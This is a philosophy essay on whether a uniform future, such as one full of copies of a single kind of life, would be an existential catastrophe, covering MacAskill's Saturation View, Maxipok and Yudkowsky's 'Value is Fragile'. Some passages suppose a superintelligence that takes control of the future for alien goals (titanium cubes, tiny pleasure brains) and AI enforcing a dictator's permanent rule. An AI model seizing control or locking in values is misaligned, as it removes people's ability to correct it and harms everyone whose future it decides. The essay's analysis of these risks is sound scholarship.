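A high limit also makes the loss easy to avoid. In the second row of the table, a civilisation could avoid any loss by creating 10,000 kinds of life and copying each 10³⁶ times. Many people who dislike a monoculture would dislike that future nearly as much. They could set the limit low enough that this future also counted as a loss, but copies would then start to lose value in much smaller populations. The theory would no longer give nearly the same results as the total view in ordinary cases, and MacAskill counts that similarity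 as one of its advantages.

### A varied but human future

MacAskill argues in his responses to readers that even a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were descended from or inspired by human ones, with no alien or inhuman kinds of mind. All that variety might lie in a small part of the landscape his theory describes. If so, the best futures are a very narrow target, which people could miss while creating a world that nearly everyone today would call a paradise.

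As the last column of the table shows, this argument works only if human-like lives are a small part of all the kinds worth having and the future is big enough to fill that part. Suppose that part is a thousandth of the whole. With 10⁴⁰ lives, the human-like kinds have plenty of room for all of them, and including inhuman minds would add no value. With 10⁵⁸ lives, the human-like kinds are full, and a future limited to them misses 90 per cent of the achievable value.

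The intuition that a world of copies would be impoverished also does little to support the argument. Many people who would hate to see one life repeated forever would be content with a future containing every kind of music, friendship, landscape and temperament that humans could enjoy. They might be glad if it also contained minds that perceived magnetic fields or thought in ways we can't follow, but the claim that the future would be missing most of its value without such minds is much stronger.

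### When variety would be the greater loss

Someone who accepts the total view can make the opposite complaint. If one kind of life is far better than the rest, a civilisation that insists on variety wastes most of its resources. Suppose the best kind yields 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of energy as any other, and a civilisation divides its energy equally among a thousand kinds. It produces about 0.2 per cent of the welfare it could have. But if every other kind yields 99.9 per cent as much as the best, the same division reduces total welfare by only about a tenth of a per cent.

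*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, considers whether the best uses of resources could be far better than the rest. It cites a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that he would give up years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. These reports suggest that a few experiences may be far better than others. However, the senses usually respond to a stimulus in proportion to its logarithm, so doubling the brightness of a light makes it look much less than twice as bright. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work in a similar way.

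MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving you ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise gives you ten years that are neither good nor bad. It would have the higher expected value if the best possible experience were more than 1,000 times as good as your best moments. They think most people would take the guaranteed years or at least be unsure. But this may only show that we can't imagine experiences so good, and they remain agnostic.

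Accepting variety as a precaution against having the wrong theory therefore has a downside. By the standards of the total view, it loses little if the best minds could be only slightly happier than the next best, but it would be an existential catastrophe if they could be a thousand times happier.

### Joyless futures, vanished species and merged cultures

A joyless monoculture would be a catastrophe because the copies would have no good experiences, and so almost everything would be missing on any view that gives welfare most of the weight. Making the copies different from one another would help very little. On the view that gives diversity 5 per cent of the weight, a joyless but perfectly varied future scores at most 5 out of 100. If only the variety of good experiences counts, as Livermore holds, it scores nothing. The joyless case therefore doesn't support the idea that uniformity alone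 could be a catastrophe.

If few species were left, new ones could restore the lost diversity but not the lost lineages, so whether the loss was permanent would depend on which of the two matters. Even a permanent loss might be a small share of all possible value. Suppose diversity makes up 5 per cent of that value, and the variety of wild species makes up a fifth of diversity's share. Losing every wild species would then remove 1 per cent of the possible value, not counting the harm to the animals themselves and to anyone who depends on them. The share would be much larger for someone who thought that life on Earth had most of the value in the reachable universe, or if our descendants never left the planet.

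A merging of the world's cultures into one would not be an existential catastrophe if people later developed new ones. But a temporary loss can become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years, uses that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty, and then gets AI that can keep him in power indefinitely. An advanced AI could enforce a fixed constitution for a very long time, because it could copy itself, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Groups that settled different star systems might also keep them permanently, since the distances would make an attack difficult. MacAskill and Assadi think some lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction.

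It is harder to say whether a loss is permanent when people are free to reverse it but don't want to. Suppose everyone comes to share the same tastes, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their descendants will ever want to be different. Greaves asks whether we should define an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential. In this example, the potential for a varied future remains, since nothing prevents people from creating one, but 99 per cent of the expected value of variety is lost. A definition based on potential would not count this change as a catastrophe, even though it is almost certain to last.

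### Boredom and the fragility of value

Much of the worry about uniformity comes from people who think an AI could take control of the future. In his essay "Value is Fragile", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. In the passage MacAskill quotes, this mind spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". Yudkowsky concludes that a future can lose nearly all its worth because one ingredient is missing.

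The argument depends on the claim that a very capable mind need not feel boredom. An intelligent system has to explore to find anything better than what it already has, but it need not value exploring for its own sake. Someone who tries fifty dishes at a restaurant and finds a favourite will eventually tire of ordering it. A machine whose only goal was to get the tastiest dish would stop trying new ones once further searching was no longer worthwhile, then order the best one for ever. Exploring might stay useful for much longer in a changing world with many competitors, but it would be less useful to a system that already controlled everything and expected no surprises.

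Even if Yudkowsky is right about boredom, his example doesn't show how bad the result would be. The single optimised experience he describes may be a wonderful one. The future could then have high welfare without variety, and on the total view it could be the best one possible. Only people who already think variety is essential would take the example to show that value is fragile.

The researcher Katja Grace replies that it doesn't seem so hard to specify a future much better than that one. The simplest way would be to add variety to the AI's goals. An AI that learned human values from examples would also be less likely to leave out boredom than a philosopher listing them from memory, because almost every record of human life shows people seeking some novelty. It might still learn to want the wrong kind or amount of variety. If people could still correct the AI, a mistake about variety wouldn't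 be permanent.

MacAskill takes Yudkowsky's side, because on the Saturation View even a happy and varied future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. But Grace could still be right, because Grace asks how hard it is to do much better than the endless replay, and a future could do that without coming close to the best possible future, which is MacAskill's standard. If the replay achieved a trillionth of the possible value, a future a million times better would still achieve only a millionth.

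### Tiny pleased brains and strange minds

In *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry mainly about a future without any joy. They picture a region ten thousand light years in radius where machines harvest the energy of every star and nobody is happy. An AI whose goal was to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible would have no use for happiness, and probably none for consciousness. They compare it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 and would have played no better if it had felt pleasure and pain. They guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is well below 50 per cent, and the chance of it caring about happy experiences is lower still.

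Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a superintelligence that values pleasure but nothing else humans care about. It might fill the galaxies with near-identical copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. They call such outcomes dystopian, and this one probably "an incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the more complex, diverse and happy future that could have existed.

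People who object to an AI's future may be objecting to several different things, which the following cases separate:

| Future | Welfare | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium cubes | None | Almost none |
| Countless different machines, none of them conscious | None | High |
| Tiny brains at maximum pleasure | Very high if only pleasure matters, perhaps low otherwise | Almost none |
| Copies of one long, full and happy life | High | Almost none between lives |
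| Strange minds with different and happy lives | High | High |

The tiny brains are a poor test of whether uniformity is bad, because they lack friends, projects and learning as well as variety. Someone who thinks these things are part of a good life can say that a future full of tiny brains is bad because each brain has low welfare. To isolate the lack of variety, we should replace the tiny brains with copies of one person who has a long and eventful life among friends. We could instead isolate the lack of the other goods by giving every tiny brain a different simple pleasure.

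Yudkowsky and Soares would clearly object to the simple pleasures, since they want people to experience "more complicated things than just maxed-out pleasure". Their view of copies of a full life is less clear. They want people who aren't doing the same things again and again, but each copy could do something new every day. Their preference for a diverse future suggests that they would still see a loss, but we can't tell from it whether they would call that loss a tragedy.

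Soares and Yudkowsky say they don't much care whether our descendants or creations have two eyes or five a billion years from now, as long as the galaxies are full of beings who care about one another and have fun. So they aren't defending the human species against other kinds of mind. They think an AI won't create strange and joyful beings unless its goals lead it to. This is a claim about how AI systems will behave, and someone can accept it without valuing variety for its own sake. A person who cares only about welfare has just as much reason to prefer a future full of joyful beings to one full of titanium cubes.

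### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

If a uniform future would be an existential catastrophe, people who want to protect the long-run future already have a reason to prevent it. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, says that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no reason to prevent a smaller loss. On the view that gives diversity 5 per cent of the weight, a happy monoculture is an OK outcome, so someone following Maxipok should be indifferent between it and a varied future.

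MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that Maxipok makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless. The first of three reasons they consider for expecting this split is that any civilisation that is good enough will gradually become close to ideal. They doubt this, because an immortal dictator could find out what is good and not care, or could avoid finding out in case it changed his mind.

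The second reason is that value might have a ceiling so low that most civilisations would come close to it. The Saturation View also has a ceiling, but almost no future would approach it, so the view doesn't help Maxipok in this way. MacAskill and Assadi also find it very implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since a hell ten times as large seems many times worse. This conflicts with MacAskill's preferred version of the Saturation View, which does have such a limit.

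The third reason is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the others that any future without it is almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reply that even then, different groups might control different parts of space, and the value of the whole would depend on how much each group controlled. The value of variety also depends on how space is divided. Suppose a thousand groups divide the reachable stars equally, and each creates 10³⁷ copies of its own favourite life. In the model with a limit of 10³⁶ lives for each kind, this future achieves 10 per cent of the possible value. That is far better than a monoculture, but it still counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is half the possible value.

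Moral uncertainty can also lead someone to expect a moderate loss from a monoculture, even when each view they consider implies that the loss is either negligible or near-total. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to the total view and a 20 per cent chance to a version of the Saturation View on which a monoculture loses nearly all possible value. If the best future is worth the same on both views, this person should expect a monoculture to lose about 20 per cent of the possible value.

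The world government that removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but reduces civilisation's value by 5 per cent shows what can go wrong if people follow Maxipok anyway. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls supporting such a government "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, though, the government would be the better choice, since 95 per cent of the value for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of all of it. The 5 per cent loss comes from both lost diversity and authoritarian control. If lost diversity accounted for one of the five percentage points, that loss alone would only just cancel out the benefit of removing a 1 per cent risk.

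MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. A choice about uniformity could meet this standard even if it carried no risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a law on copying digital minds would lower the chance of a permanent monoculture by 10 percentage points, and that a monoculture would lose 5 per cent of the future's possible value. The law would then be worth 0.5 per cent of that value, five times the threshold.

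*Better Futures* gives a further reason to care about losses of this kind. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and that if we do, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 per cent. Improving them from 10 to 12.5 per cent would also add 2 per cent, so if greater variety could produce even that small an improvement, it would be as important as eliminating the risk. These numbers are rough guesses, and MacAskill accepts that improving good futures is probably harder than preventing disasters.

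### Whether "catastrophe" is the right word

Any definition based on the share of the best feasible value will count some very good futures as catastrophes if the best futures are good enough. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily among diverse cultures, with no war and very little suffering. Most of us would be delighted to leave our descendants such a world, but MacAskill thinks its improvement on the present may be small compared with that of the best feasible futures. If it were permanent and had only a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future, it would count as an existential catastrophe even on his narrow definition.

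One response is to accept this and treat "existential catastrophe" as a technical term whose meaning differs from the ordinary one, like "work" in physics. But the word "catastrophe" influences what people think they may do. Governments declare emergencies, restrict freedoms and spend heavily to prevent catastrophes. A group that believed a happy but uniform future was as bad as extinction might feel entitled to impose variety by force, or to risk extinction for the chance of a more diverse future. The evidence for valuing diversity in itself is much too weak to justify either.

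A percentage also doesn't show that a joyless future has no one in it to benefit from anything, while a happy monoculture has vast numbers of people with lives they are glad to live. The complaint about the monoculture is that other kinds of life could have existed beside or instead of theirs. A better term for what is at stake there is "existential hope", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord pair with existential risk and use to mean the chance of something extremely good happening. Someone who thinks a varied future would be far better than the monoculture can call it a great hope, and say how much better and why, without calling the monoculture a disaster.
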